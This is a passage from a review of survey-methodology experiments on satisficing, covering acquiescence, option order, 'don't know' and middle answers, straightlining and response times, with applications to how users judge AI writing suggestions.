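The case for blaming bad respondents is strong but indirect. People weren't randomly assigned to the two panels, so the panels may differ in other ways, and the whole drop from 11.7 to 4.9 points can't be attributed to fraud. Education made no clear difference in either direction in the better panel, so the old finding isn't restored. The study therefore removes an awkward result for satisficing theory but doesn't support the prediction that less able people acquiesce more.

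Experiments on AI advice face the same risk when they recruit participants online, as Buçinca and colleagues did. A participant who accepts every suggestion to finish sooner looks exactly like someone who trusts the AI too much. If many participants rush like this, a study will overstate overreliance among real users, who may care about the result of their work.

### Asking about the thing itself

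Cruz and colleagues advise researchers to avoid agree/disagree wording where they can, preferably by showing people a claim and its opposite and asking which is more likely to be true. Otherwise, they recommend assigning the opposite versions at random. For attitudes, the usual alternative is an item-specific question, also called construct-specific, which asks directly about what the researcher wants to measure. For example, it asks people how often the buses are on time instead of whether they agree that the buses are usually on time.

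The direct question also takes less work to answer. Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, break down the steps for answering each format. The table applies those steps to someone whose buses are on time about half the time.

| Step | "The buses are usually on time": agree or disagree? | "How often are the buses on time?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the words | Read the statement | Read the question |
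| Identify what it measures | Notice that "usually" makes this about frequency | The options, from "never" to "always", make this clear |
| Form an answer | "About half the time" | "About half the time" |
| Place it on a scale | Imagine a scale from never to always | Not needed |
| Compare it with the statement | Judge how far "half the time" is from "usually" | Not needed |
| Choose a side | Decide whether that distance means disagreeing | Not needed |
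| Choose an option | Choose between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" | Choose "about half the time" |

The extra steps give people more reason to take a shortcut, and they can also mislead people who answer carefully. Saris and colleagues point out that someone may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because they are always happy. A passenger whose buses are never late might disagree that they are "usually" on time, and the researcher would count this as a complaint.

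Dykema and colleagues consider experiments in the European Social Survey the most compelling evidence for direct questions. In one experiment, run in 14 countries, researchers estimated how much of the variation in answers reflected people's actual opinions. When people answered a direct question about how often family doctors treat patients as equals, the figure was 76%. It fell to 40% when they had to agree or disagree that doctors "usually" do this, and to 18% when the statement said "rarely". But on whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, the figure was only 21% for the direct question, compared with 48% for the "usually" statement. Patients probably don't know what their doctors hide, and a better question format doesn't help when people have no opinion to report.

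Other results are less favourable to direct questions. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the formats in a large American election survey and found direct questions no more reliable or valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. In Dykema and colleagues' own experiment, 64 people answered questions about trust in medical researchers in one format or the other. The agree/disagree version was more reliable, meaning that people's answers to its items were more consistent with one another, but neither version was more valid. Consistency can be misleading because someone who agrees with everything is very consistent. The direct questions did seem to make people think harder, judging by how long they took and how they behaved while answering.

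Direct questions are still better for most purposes. They don't give people a statement to agree with by default, and they rule out "disagree" answers like the happy person's. But the gain in accuracy varies and is sometimes zero.

An AI tool's accept and reject buttons are an agree/disagree format, and a designer could replace them with a direct question. For example, the tool could ask the student whether the hypothesis should go at the start, after the background section or at the end, and only then show the AI's preference. The student could no longer answer by agreeing, but could still pick the first option on the list.

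## Experiments on option order, "don't know" and middle answers

A student who has to say where the hypothesis should go can save effort by choosing the first option on the list. If the designer adds "not sure" or "no strong preference", the student can save effort by choosing either of those instead. Survey researchers have run experiments on all three shortcuts. The evidence that satisficing causes them is fairly strong for option order, mixed for "don't know" and weak for middle answers.

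### Why position matters

Under Krosnick's theory, visible lists should favour early options, because readers stop early or give each later option less thought. Spoken lists should favour the last option, because the interviewer pauses for an answer only after reading it. Suppose the question is "What would improve your local buses most?" and the options are lower fares, more frequent buses, newer vehicles and better shelters. On a screen, people see lower fares first and judge the other options against it. Over the telephone, they have heard better shelters most recently and are still thinking about it when the interviewer stops.

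Krosnick and Alwin (1987) point out in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* that long lists are more complicated when an interviewer reads them aloud. People are likely to store the first few options in long-term memory and still have the last few in short-term memory, so they may choose options at both ends more often and those in the middle less often. Showing the options on a printed card removes this problem.

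The theory predicts that the same shortcut should favour opposite ends of the list on the screen and on the telephone, which makes it easier to test against other explanations. For example, if people chose the first option because they thought it was the researcher's favourite, they should prefer it whether they read it or heard it.

Option order affects rating scales differently because their options form a sequence. After hearing "very satisfied, fairly satisfied", most people can guess the rest, so they can move along the scale from whichever end comes first and stop at the first point close enough to their own view. A passenger whose opinion lies between "fairly satisfied" and "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" will tend to pick "fairly satisfied" if the scale starts at the satisfied end, and "neither" if it starts at the other. This reasoning predicts primacy in both modes, but only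 small effects, since an answer moves only to a neighbouring point. In an eye-tracking experiment with 84 people, reversing an agree/disagree scale had only a small effect, which was more likely when the options ran down the page than when they ran across it.

### Thirteen qualities in two orders

Krosnick and Alwin tested the prediction for visible lists with the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents saw a card listing thirteen qualities and chose the three most desirable for a child to have. Two-thirds saw the qualities in the usual order, and the rest saw them in reverse. The table shows how often people picked six of the qualities, with each one's place on the list in brackets.

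| Quality | Usual order (905 people) | Reverse order (446 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has good manners | 26.4% (1st) | 10.1% (13th) |
| Tries hard to succeed | 19.1% (2nd) | 14.6% (12th) |
| Is honest | 65.7% (3rd) | 48.4% (11th) |
| Is responsible | 34.1% (10th) | 33.4% (4th) |
| Is considerate of others | 24.9% (11th) | 39.5% (3rd) |
| Is a good student | 6.5% (13th) | 16.4% (1st) |

Honesty was the most popular quality in both versions, so people weren't answering at random. But "good manners" fell from fifth most popular to eleventh when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. The advantage went mostly to the first three positions on the card. For example, "being responsible" became no more popular when it moved from tenth position to fourth.

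These figures also suggest something closer to weak satisficing than to strong satisficing. A strong satisficer could simply name the first three qualities on the card. If many people had done so, all three would have gained about equally from being at the top. But "trying hard to succeed" gained only 4.5 points, so probably no more than about 5% of respondents did this. The larger gains for manners and honesty must have come mainly from people who chose among the options but favored the early ones.

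Order made almost no difference when the same people then chose the three *least* important qualities. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because the list was shorter by then and respondents knew it better. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

The experiment's randomisation was also flawed. People who got the usual order were better educated than those who got the reverse. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

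They then compared two groups of respondents. One had no education beyond high school and scored 6 or less out of 10 on a vocabulary test. The other had been to college and scored at least 7. In the less educated group, all six qualities at the ends of the list, three at each end, showed significant order effects. Only one of the six did in the other group. Part of this difference came from group size, since effects are harder to detect in a smaller group. But for four of the six qualities, the effect was also substantially larger among the less educated.

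### Two options over the telephone

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 split-ballot experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys carried out between 1995 and 2000. Each experiment reversed the order of two answer options for some respondents.

On average, an option was 2.2 percentage points more popular when people heard it last. This recency effect was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, while only 1.8% showed a significant primacy effect. The theory predicts this direction, but most experiments showed no significant effect either way.

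Order may still have had an effect in most of the questions. The experiments had 853 respondents on average. When a sample of that size is split in half and answers are evenly divided, the gap between the halves has to reach nearly seven percentage points to be statistically significant. A two-point effect would usually go undetected in a single experiment and appear only when researchers pool many of them.

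Education made a clear difference to the recency effect. The table shows the average effect for three groups and how much it grew as questions became harder to understand. Holbrook and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of sentences and the length of the sentences and words. The last column gives the change in the effect when difficulty rose by a tenth of the range from easiest to hardest.

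| Education | Average recency effect | Increase with harder wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than high school | 2.9 points | 2.8 points |
| High school | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| At least some college | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |

Harder wording increased the order effect a lot among people who hadn't been to college and hardly at all among those who had. Krosnick's formula predicts this kind of interaction between difficulty and ability, and Holbrook and colleagues describe their study as the first to find it for response order. Researchers have rarely observed such interactions, so this is one of the better results for the theory. The formula also implies that a long series of earlier questions should affect less educated people most, but the groups did not differ significantly in that respect.

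The recency effect also depended on the form of the question. Some questions seem complete before the options arrive, such as "How do you feel about the bus service? Is it reliable or unreliable?" A respondent may begin to answer after the first sentence, then accept the first option that matches. Other questions make it clear from the start that options will follow, for example by opening with "Which of the following". The recency effect was 1.5 points smaller for the first kind of question than for the second, and 4.5 points smaller among people who hadn't finished high school.

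Holbrook and colleagues thought that interviewers' pauses might explain this, so they measured them in recordings of 71 interviews. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after an opening sentence that sounded complete, compared with 0.32 seconds between the two options of another kind of question. The difference was in the expected direction but tiny and only marginally significant, and the recordings covered just one question of each type.

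Besides the importance of the topic, which made no difference to order effects in the study that Krosnick's 1999 review cites, two predicted causes did not work as expected:

- **Age.** Working memory declines in old age, so older people should show larger effects. The average was 2.1 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.2 for everyone else.
- **Question position.** The effect grew with the number of earlier questions across the full set of surveys, but not among the 285 experiments that came after 20 questions or fewer.

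An earlier analysis of experiments from the 1970s found larger effects among older people. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that education explained the difference, because older Americans then had much less schooling than younger ones and the gap has since narrowed. Age may still matter for hard questions, because difficult wording increased the recency effect more than twice as much among older respondents as among younger ones.

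This research suggests that if a tool asks users to choose a reason from a menu, the top entries will be chosen somewhat too often. Shuffling the list for each person, the usual remedy, only spreads this bias evenly across the options. Someone who always takes the top entry will still give uninformative answers, and they will be harder to recognise as careless because the entry changes each time.

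### Where people look

The experiments above show that order changes answers, but not whether people skip the later options or read everything and still prefer the early ones. To find out, Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded people's eye movements during a web survey. Respondents spent more time looking at the first few options in a list than at the ones near the end, and they tended to choose the options that came first.

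This is the most direct evidence that unequal attention contributes to primacy. It fits both versions of the shortcut, stopping early and thinking less about each successive option. But looking time is an imperfect measure of thought. A person may look longer at the first option to work out what kind of list they are reading, or to check the wording after deciding on it.

Galesic and colleagues also found that people seldom read definitions one mouse click away and paid little attention to options that the page hid at first. Some respondents took these shortcuts more than others. A designer who puts an AI's sources or the full text of a suggestion behind a link should probably expect similar neglect, even from users who then have to write a reason.

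In *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, Kaminska and Foulsham (2014) extended eye-tracking beyond web surveys to the printed cards that interviewers hand to respondents.

Layout can also change answers because people read meaning into it. They expect the option at the top or on the left to be one end of a scale, with the others following in order. Neuert and Yan, in *Re-examining the middle means typical and the left and top means first heuristics*, repeated two older web experiments on these expectations with eye tracking. Respondents needed more effort to process options in an unexpected order. So when reordering the options changes the answers, the reason may not be carelessness, because even careful respondents may use the layout to work out what the options mean.

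### "Don't know" as a shortcut

Researchers can let people avoid giving an opinion by listing "don't know" among the options or by first asking whether they have an opinion at all (a filter). The traditional argument for both is that people without an opinion will otherwise feel pressed to invent one. Satisficing theory adds the risk that people who have an opinion, or could form one, will say "don't know" to avoid the work of forming an answer.

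Offering a "no opinion" option can greatly affect the results. In an experiment that Krosnick and Alwin describe in *Satisficing*, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations really wanted peace with Israel. Without a filter, people who trusted one group had a strong tendency to trust the other. When a filter removed those who said they had no opinion, the relationship disappeared.

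Krosnick and Alwin point out that nobody can be sure which result is right, because people could have been satisficing with or without the filter. Those who answered the unfiltered questions may have had no view and given the same answer to both. Those who used the filter to opt out may have had views but preferred not to work them out.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tried to settle the matter in 2002 with nine experiments in three household surveys, comparing questions with and without a "no opinion" option. The option attracted four groups in particular:

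- people with less education
- people answering questions late in the survey
- people who put little effort into their answers
- people who answered in secret rather than out loud to an interviewer.

The researchers then checked whether answers got worse when they left out the "no opinion" option. If its absence had forced people to invent opinions, their answers should have been less stable over time and should have changed less sensibly when the researchers altered a relevant detail of the question. Neither happened. The researchers concluded that "no opinion" options may not improve the data and may lose some real opinions.

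The effect of question position is the strongest part of this evidence. A question's position doesn't change how much people already know about its topic, so a rise in "don't know" answers towards the end of the survey looks like a loss of effort. People with less education, by contrast, may say "don't know" more often because they know less about the topics. The effect of secrecy is harder to interpret, because people without an interviewer listening may feel free either to be lazy or to admit what they don't know.

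In a 1993 article, Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg reported asking the same people three questions about nuclear power in Sweden. The first offered a "don't know" option, and 15% took it. The later two did not offer one, and only 3% and 4% gave no opinion. So at least 11 of the 15 percentage points came from people who gave an answer when "don't know" wasn't offered.

Gilljam and Granberg checked whether the later answers were meaningful, since people can answer without having an opinion. Among people who had first said "don't know", answers to the later two questions correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.82 among everyone else. Their answers also predicted their votes in a referendum on nuclear power 76% of the time, compared with 94% for the others. Many of these people evidently had real leanings, but weaker or less consistent ones, so their "don't know" was only partly accurate.

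"Don't know" can also be an honest answer, either because people have searched their memory and found nothing or because they are ambivalent. A passenger whose bus is excellent in the morning and terrible at night knows plenty but can't honestly summarise it in one rating. Krosnick's own 1999 review lists ambivalence among the causes of "don't know" answers, along with unclear questions, fear of looking foolish and reluctance to reveal an opinion. In these cases the respondent may have done all the work that satisficing is supposed to avoid.

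Krosnick's advice to leave out the "don't know" option makes sense for attitudes that most people hold at least vaguely, but less sense for facts or for obscure topics on which many people have nothing to report. A required reasoning prompt often asks about something closer to a fact, such as whether an AI's suggestion is correct. If a student can't tell whether moving the hypothesis would help, making them accept or reject the suggestion hides their doubt and may put a bad change into the proposal. A "not sure" button would at least record the doubt, and a teacher could look at those suggestions. But it would also give a tired student a new way to avoid reading the suggestions. Whether the button improves decisions depends on what happens to the suggestions afterwards, a step that surveys don't have.

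### What a middle answer means

A middle option seems ideal for a satisficer because it is easy to find, commits the respondent to nothing, and is simple to defend. Krosnick therefore expected that some people who lean one way would pick the middle rather than work out which way they lean, or how far.

Ordinary split-ballot experiments can't test this well. Suppose half the respondents see only "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", and they split 50 to 50. The other half also see "neither", and 20% choose it, leaving 40% on each side. That 20% could be neutral people who would otherwise have had to take a side, or people with a leaning who chose "neither" to avoid reporting it. The figures would be the same in either case.

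In older experiments, more people chose a middle answer when one was offered, but the results were mixed on whether offering it changed the balance among the remaining answers. These experiments also tended to use middle options with a definite meaning, such as keeping the marijuana laws "the same as now". Modern questionnaires mostly use "neither agree nor disagree", which is also true of someone with no opinion.

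In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) examined why people choose the middle answer. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked 3,113 people one question each, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweigh its dangers. Anyone who chose "neither" then said whether they had no real opinion or had an opinion "right in the middle". People who said it was something else explained in their own words, and coders sorted these explanations.

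| Topic | No opinion | Truly neutral | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| GM food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Most of the middle answers were hidden "don't knows". On the European Commission, 29% of respondents openly said "don't know" and another 30% chose the middle. Adding the hidden "don't knows" brings the share without an opinion to just over half. When the hidden "don't knows" were counted as middle answers, men and people interested in politics seemed significantly more favourable to the Commission. These differences were no longer significant once the researchers moved them out of the middle, partly because the remaining sample was smaller.

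Sturgis and colleagues attribute the hidden "don't knows" to embarrassment rather than laziness. People who feel they ought to have an opinion don't want to admit to an interviewer that they have none. Those who hid their "don't know" in the middle answer reported more interest in politics or science than those who said it openly, although the difference for nanotechnology fell just short of significance. If they had chosen the middle answer from a lack of motivation, they should have reported less interest.

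The researchers tested whether people chose "neither" only because "don't know" wasn't on the card. They took a new sample of 2,084 people and showed a random half of them a card that included it. The number choosing "neither" did not fall on either of the two topics tested. On the European Commission, open "don't knows" rose by 7 points, but the whole increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. So the extra option did not draw out the "don't knows" hidden among people who chose "neither", and it may have given people with opinions a reason to stop thinking.

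The study is good evidence that "neither" often doesn't mean neutral, but weaker evidence against satisficing. A person who didn't want to think about the European Commission could choose "neither" and then, when the interviewer asked why, truthfully say they had no real opinion. The follow-up question can't distinguish people who had nothing to draw on from people who could have formed a view but didn't try. Sturgis and colleagues also chose obscure topics on purpose, so the share of "neither" answers that mean "no opinion" would probably be lower for a familiar topic like local buses.

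In another experiment, in 2009, Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas looked for hidden leanings instead. They asked people who chose the middle answer whether they leaned one way, and found that using those leanings didn't make the answers better at predicting related attitudes. They concluded that people who chose the middle "belonged there". This counts against the idea that many of them were concealing a clear preference to save effort, but as Sturgis and colleagues note, it doesn't rule out that they had no opinion.

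Middle answers can have other meanings too. Hoehne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, distinguish indifference from ambivalence, in which a person has strong feelings on both sides. In another experiment, people's interpretations of a midpoint included "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure" and "neutral". *I have to pick a percentage now* similarly argues that the meaning of moderate answers in general is often indeterminate.

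Removing the middle option doesn't solve the problem, because some people really are neutral. Suppose that 20 of 100 respondents have no leaning, and a researcher asks them the same question twice. All 20 can choose the middle option both times if there is one. Otherwise they have to pick a side, and if they pick at random, about 10 of them will switch sides the second time. This makes the answers less reliable, because they would show changes of opinion that never happened.

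Studies of reliability disagree, however. The sociologist Duane Alwin found that three-point scales were less reliable than two-point scales, perhaps because people are unsure how to use an ambiguous middle answer. Four- and five-point scales were about equally reliable. But in six telephone surveys, leaving out the middle answer made the data worse for some types of question, including those with "about equally" in the middle. It never improved the data for scales that run from none to a lot.

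Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping a middle option but changing its label, or following it with a question about what the respondent meant. The same ambiguity affects the confidence ratings that some AI tools require, and answers of 50% on probability scales. A user who rates their confidence 3 out of 5 may be moderately sure, may have no idea, or may have clicked the middle without thinking. Removing the 3 would make the user look more decided without making them think harder. A short follow-up question could distinguish "I checked and I'm still unsure" from "I haven't checked", but users who want to finish quickly have a reason to pick whichever answer lets them continue.

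## Identical answers across items and what response times add

A user who rates their confidence 3 out of 5 for eight suggestions in a row may have stopped thinking. Survey researchers call this pattern straightlining or nondifferentiation.

Identical answers are a particular worry in grids, which list several statements down the side and one set of answers across the top. For example, a bus company might ask passengers how far they agree that its buses are clean, punctual and cheap, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A passenger who ticks 4 for every statement makes a straight vertical line. That passenger may have reused one reasonable-looking answer to finish quickly, or may simply like everything about the buses.

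### Three measures

The simplest measure records whether all of a person's answers in a grid are identical. It misses someone who ticks 4 seven times and 5 once.

The second measure is the standard deviation of a person's answers, roughly how far the answers typically lie from that person's average. RDocumentation lists it among the checks in resquin, a software package for assessing the quality of survey answers.

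The third measure uses the share of a person's answers at each point on the scale. Roth (2025), in the package's manual page for *resp_nondifferentiation*, gives the formula as

1 − Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. If a passenger gives eight 4s, the share of 4s is 1 and the result is 1 − 1² = 0. If the passenger gives six 4s, one 5 and one 3, the shares are 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and the result is 1 − (36 + 1 + 1)/64, or about 0.41. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the person's eight will differ, if the first goes back before the second draw.

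| Eight answers | All identical? | Standard deviation | One minus squared shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight 4s | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Six 4s, one 5, one 3 | No | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Four 3s, four 4s | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four 1s, four 5s | No | 2 | 0.5 |

As the last two rows show, the standard deviation depends on how far apart the answers are, while the third measure depends only on how evenly they are spread over the points used. All three measures miss people who click at random, because random answers vary a lot.

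### How common it is

*Straightlining in Web survey panels over time* (Schonlau and Toepoel, 2015) studied ten grids in a Dutch panel whose members answer online surveys every month. In the first year, fewer than 2% of respondents straightlined on each of six grids, while between 14.5% and 46.2% did on the other four.

The difference depends mostly on whether identical answers could be true. One of the six grids asked how much confidence people had in 16 institutions, including the Dutch parliament and the United Nations, on an 11-point scale. Few people who thought about it would rate all 16 the same, and only 1% did. One of the other four asked whether people had been to any of 11 kinds of performance, including theatre and cinema, in the past year. Someone who never goes out can truthfully answer "no" to everything.

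Obviously careless straightlining was therefore rare in this panel. Low effort may have been more common, since a person can skim a grid and still vary the answers a little.

### Identical answers that are true

Straightlining, or giving identical answers across items, can result from satisficing, but it can also have other causes. In *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, Reuning and Plutzer (2020) call it valid when a respondent reads the questions carefully, answers truthfully and still gives identical answers. For example, a teenager who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about being bullied. Researchers often treat straightlining as a sign of bad data and delete the responses of people who do it, which Reuning and Plutzer argue is a logical mistake.

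To find out how often this might happen, they simulated 1,000 respondents who all answered carefully. The simulation copied a set of five statements about satisfaction with life from a large American survey. Each simulated person had a true level of satisfaction, and their private answer to each statement was

private answer = validity × true level + random error

Validity is how strongly the statement reflects the person's satisfaction. The simulation then converted the private answer into one of six options, and any value above 1 became "strongly agree".

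If a very satisfied person has a true level of 2 and the questions have a validity of 0.8, their private answers centre on 1.6, well above the cutoff of 1 for "strongly agree". With a random error whose standard deviation is 0.7, each answer stays above 1 about 80% of the time, and all five do about 34% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the chance for all five to about 54%, so better questions make this careful person more likely to straightline.

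The same thing happened across the whole simulated sample:

| Simulated questions | Careful respondents who straightlined |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 7.3% |
| Less random error | 11.4% |
| Higher validity | 11.0% |
| Both | 16.3% |

In the real survey, 16.4% of respondents straightlined on these statements. Reuning and Plutzer point out that this nearly matches their last row, so a researcher who deleted the straightliners might mainly remove careful respondents. However, the random error in the real data was close to the baseline, where careful answering produced only 7.3% straightlining. On that comparison, careful answering would explain a little under half of the real straightlining. Satisficing could account for much of the rest, though the simulation can't show that it does.

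Deleting careful straightliners also distorts results. Reuning and Plutzer used their simulated answers to estimate how much experiencing discrimination lowers life satisfaction. Removing the straightliners made the estimated effect 13% smaller with the baseline questions and 24% smaller with the best ones. Most of the deleted people had chosen "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" throughout, so the analysis lost many of its most and least satisfied respondents.

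### Reverse-worded items

Researchers use opposite statements to detect acquiescence, but they can also use them to distinguish many true straightlined answers from careless ones. If the bus grid includes both "the buses are clean" and "the buses are dirty", a passenger who ticks 4 for both has contradicted themselves.

In the baseline simulation, reversing one statement cut straightlining among careful respondents from 7.3% to 0.14%. If 5% of real respondents straightlined on a grid with one reversed statement, almost all of those straightliners would probably have answered carelessly, misread the reversed statement or agreed by default. Reversing a statement with a natural opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", is safer than adding "not", but some questions have no natural opposite. Reuning and Plutzer give the example of asking people how often they did *not* protest.

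Reversal also fails for people with moderate opinions. A passenger who finds the buses neither clean nor dirty can honestly tick 3 for both statements. When Reuning and Plutzer simulated a population with many moderate opinions and offered a neutral option, 4% of careful respondents chose the middle answer throughout, with or without reversed statements.

The flawed suggestions that Tao and colleagues planted work much like reversed statements, since a student who accepted all eight had to be wrong about some. But spotting a flawed suggestion takes knowledge as well as the reading needed to see that "clean" and "dirty" conflict, so a student could read all eight carefully and still accept them.

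### What response times add

Online surveys can record how long people take to answer, which gives researchers a sign of effort that doesn't depend on the answers. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, analysed 5,523 members of the same Dutch panel. They counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word in the question.

In each of the eight grids the study examined, people who sped through the grid were more likely to straightline on it. The table shows four of the grids.

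| Topic of grid | Items | Straightlined when speeding | Straightlined when not speeding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigrants | 8 | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Marriage | 7 | 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Effects of mothers working | 3 | 28.3% | 9.1% |
| How much mothers should work | 4 | 49.6% | 26.9% |

The first two rows are the most informative because both grids contain opposing statements, such as one welcoming a mix of cultures and another complaining of too many people of foreign origin. Someone with a firm opinion on immigration should agree with one and disagree with the other. Yet nearly a third of the people who sped gave identical answers to all eight statements, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. Such a large difference is hard to explain without low effort.

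The last row is more ambiguous. In that grid, respondents said whether mothers should work full-time, part-time or not at all when their children are at various ages. A person could sincerely think part-time work is best at every age, and so quickly give the same answer to every item.

Fast answers can also come from settled opinions. For example, a passenger who complains about the buses every week needs little time to rate them. Zhang and Conrad cite earlier research in which people who answered faster gave more extreme ratings, as people with well-formed opinions would. In another study, people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed it.

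The threshold of 300 milliseconds per word is also fairly high. Zhang and Conrad note that college students typically take about 200 milliseconds to read a word. A student would need 10 seconds to read a 50-word question and could spend almost 5 more seconds choosing an answer and still count as speeding. Respondents sped on an average of 15 of the 54 questions, so one fast answer isn't good evidence that a person didn't think.

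Repeated speeding is a stronger sign of satisficing. Zhang and Conrad's "persistent speeders", who were in the fastest quarter of respondents in both halves of the questionnaire, straightlined on an average of 1.9 of the eight grids, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. The difference was larger among less educated people. Among men with only primary education, persistent speeders straightlined on about three times as many grids as other respondents, compared with about 1.3 times as many among men with a university degree. This fits Krosnick's idea that low motivation harms answers more when ability is also low.

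These comparisons are correlations, and part of the link may be mechanical, since clicking straight down a column is quicker than moving back and forth. Experiments are better evidence that speeding and straightlining share a cause. In the six web experiments in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, people who answered too fast saw a message asking them to take their time. They sped less on later questions than people who got no message, and they straightlined less.

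A very short response time can show that someone didn't read the question, but a long one doesn't prove that they thought about it, because they may have been struggling with the wording or doing something else. Zhang and Conrad cite a study of factual questions in which wrong answers took longer than right ones.

Response times have the same limit in AI tools. If a student accepts a 60-word suggestion after two seconds, they almost certainly haven't read it, because reading it would take about 12 seconds at a typical student's speed. But spending 30 seconds on the step doesn't show that they read it, because they may have spent most of that time typing the reason.

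### Whether the same people keep doing it

Straightlining became more common as members of the Dutch panel gained experience. Schonlau and Toepoel found that the share giving all 16 institutions the same rating rose from 1.0% in the first year to 3.1% in the seventh. Members also used the same short grid to evaluate most surveys they took, and straightlining on it increased for about four years, to around 8%. Schonlau and Toepoel suggest that people answer tedious questions less carefully once the novelty of being on a panel wears off.

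*Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, found no change in satisficing in an experiment with six rounds of questions. It measured other shortcuts (primacy, "don't know" answers and acquiescence), so straightlining may behave differently.

A rising rate doesn't show whether the same people straightline every time. *Identifying Optimizers, Extremists, and Indifferents* followed individuals through three rounds of a panel survey and found that a person's pattern of satisficing in one round predicted their pattern in the next. Speed is also fairly stable within a single survey. In Zhang and Conrad's study, 65% of the people in the fastest quarter during the first half of the questionnaire were still in it during the second half, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

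The remaining third slowed down relative to others. *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents* (Greszki, Meyer and Schoen, 2015) found in nine online surveys that individuals' behaviour varied considerably during a survey, and it recommends checking each page as well as each person. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* compared several surveys of the same panel and found that no age or education group consistently straightlined more, so age and education are poor substitutes for observing how people answer.

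### Breaking up the grid

If grids encourage straightlining, showing the items separately should reduce it. Roßmann, Gummer and Silber (2018), in *Mitigating Satisficing in Cognitively Demanding Grid Questions*, tested this in two web experiments. Separate items significantly reduced nondifferentiation and also reduced answers with no content, such as "don't know". People took longer to answer the separate items, which could mean they thought more or simply that the format was more work.

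More varied answers are not necessarily more accurate. In *Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once*, Nosek, Sriram and Umansky (2012) checked accuracy more directly in two large web studies by testing whether answers were related to other measures as expected. Showing items one at a time left far fewer questions unanswered but did not change the validity of the answers. Respondents also completed the items faster when they were shown separately, the opposite of what Roßmann and colleagues found.

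Small grids may do little harm. The General Social Survey randomly assigned some web respondents to see questions about abortion and suicide in grids of three or four items, and others to see them on separate screens. In *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*, Sparkman, Wells and colleagues (2024) found only two significant differences in the answers, neither of which remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but they didn't measure straightlining.

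An AI tool that shows eight suggestions on one page, each with its own accept button, is laid out much like a survey grid. Showing the suggestions one at a time would probably make it harder to click straight down the page, but the survey experiments give less reason to expect that users would judge the suggestions better.

### Straightlining with an AI interviewer

Straightlining also happens in telephone interviews, where respondents see no grid. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) built an AI telephone interviewer and tested it on 104 members of an American survey panel. In the second of two trials, 30 people completed the interview, which had either 46 or 123 questions. The researchers noticed a couple of cases in which people tried to give the same answer to a series of questions without listening to each one in full. Answering before hearing the whole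 question is more direct evidence of low effort than a line of identical ticks.

Leybzon and colleagues note that human interviewers often learn to recognise straightlining and stop the survey, while their AI had no way to detect it. They suggest that people may feel freer to straightline with an AI because they don't feel accountable to it. The trials can't test this because they had no comparison group with a human interviewer. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning people to a human or AI interviewer and including reversed statements in both interviews.

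## Experiments on questionnaire length and question position

If tiredness makes people satisfice, the student with eight AI suggestions should think less about the eighth than about the first. Comparing the reasons the student typed for the two suggestions can't show this, because the eighth may need less explaining. Survey researchers have the same problem with late questions, which they handle by varying where those questions appear.

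Suppose a bus company's questionnaire has an early grid about drivers, on which 5% of passengers straightline, and a final grid about ticket machines, on which 20% do. Tiredness might explain the gap, but so might the topic, since few people have varied opinions about ticket machines. The company can separate the two explanations by putting the ticket machine grid first for a random half of passengers. If 12% of them straightline on it, position accounts for eight points of the gap and the grid itself for the other seven.

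Even when question position is randomised, earlier questions can change later answers through their content, for instance by reminding passengers of a fare increase. People also drop out of long web surveys, and those who finish are probably more patient than those who quit, so late answers may look more careful than they would if everyone had stayed.

### Announced length and late questions

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, varied length and question position in a web survey. They told people the questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and presented blocks of related questions in random order. People promised a shorter questionnaire could go on to answer the remaining questions.

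The longer the announced length, the fewer people started and finished the questionnaire. Late in the questionnaire, people answered faster, varied their answers less within grids and wrote less in text boxes. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that late questions went unanswered more often. Lower effort explains both the speed and the unanswered questions. Practice could also explain the speed, since people get used to a questionnaire's format, but it doesn't explain why they left more questions blank.

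The decline may be larger than these results show, because people who agreed to 10 minutes and then volunteered for more were probably keener than average.

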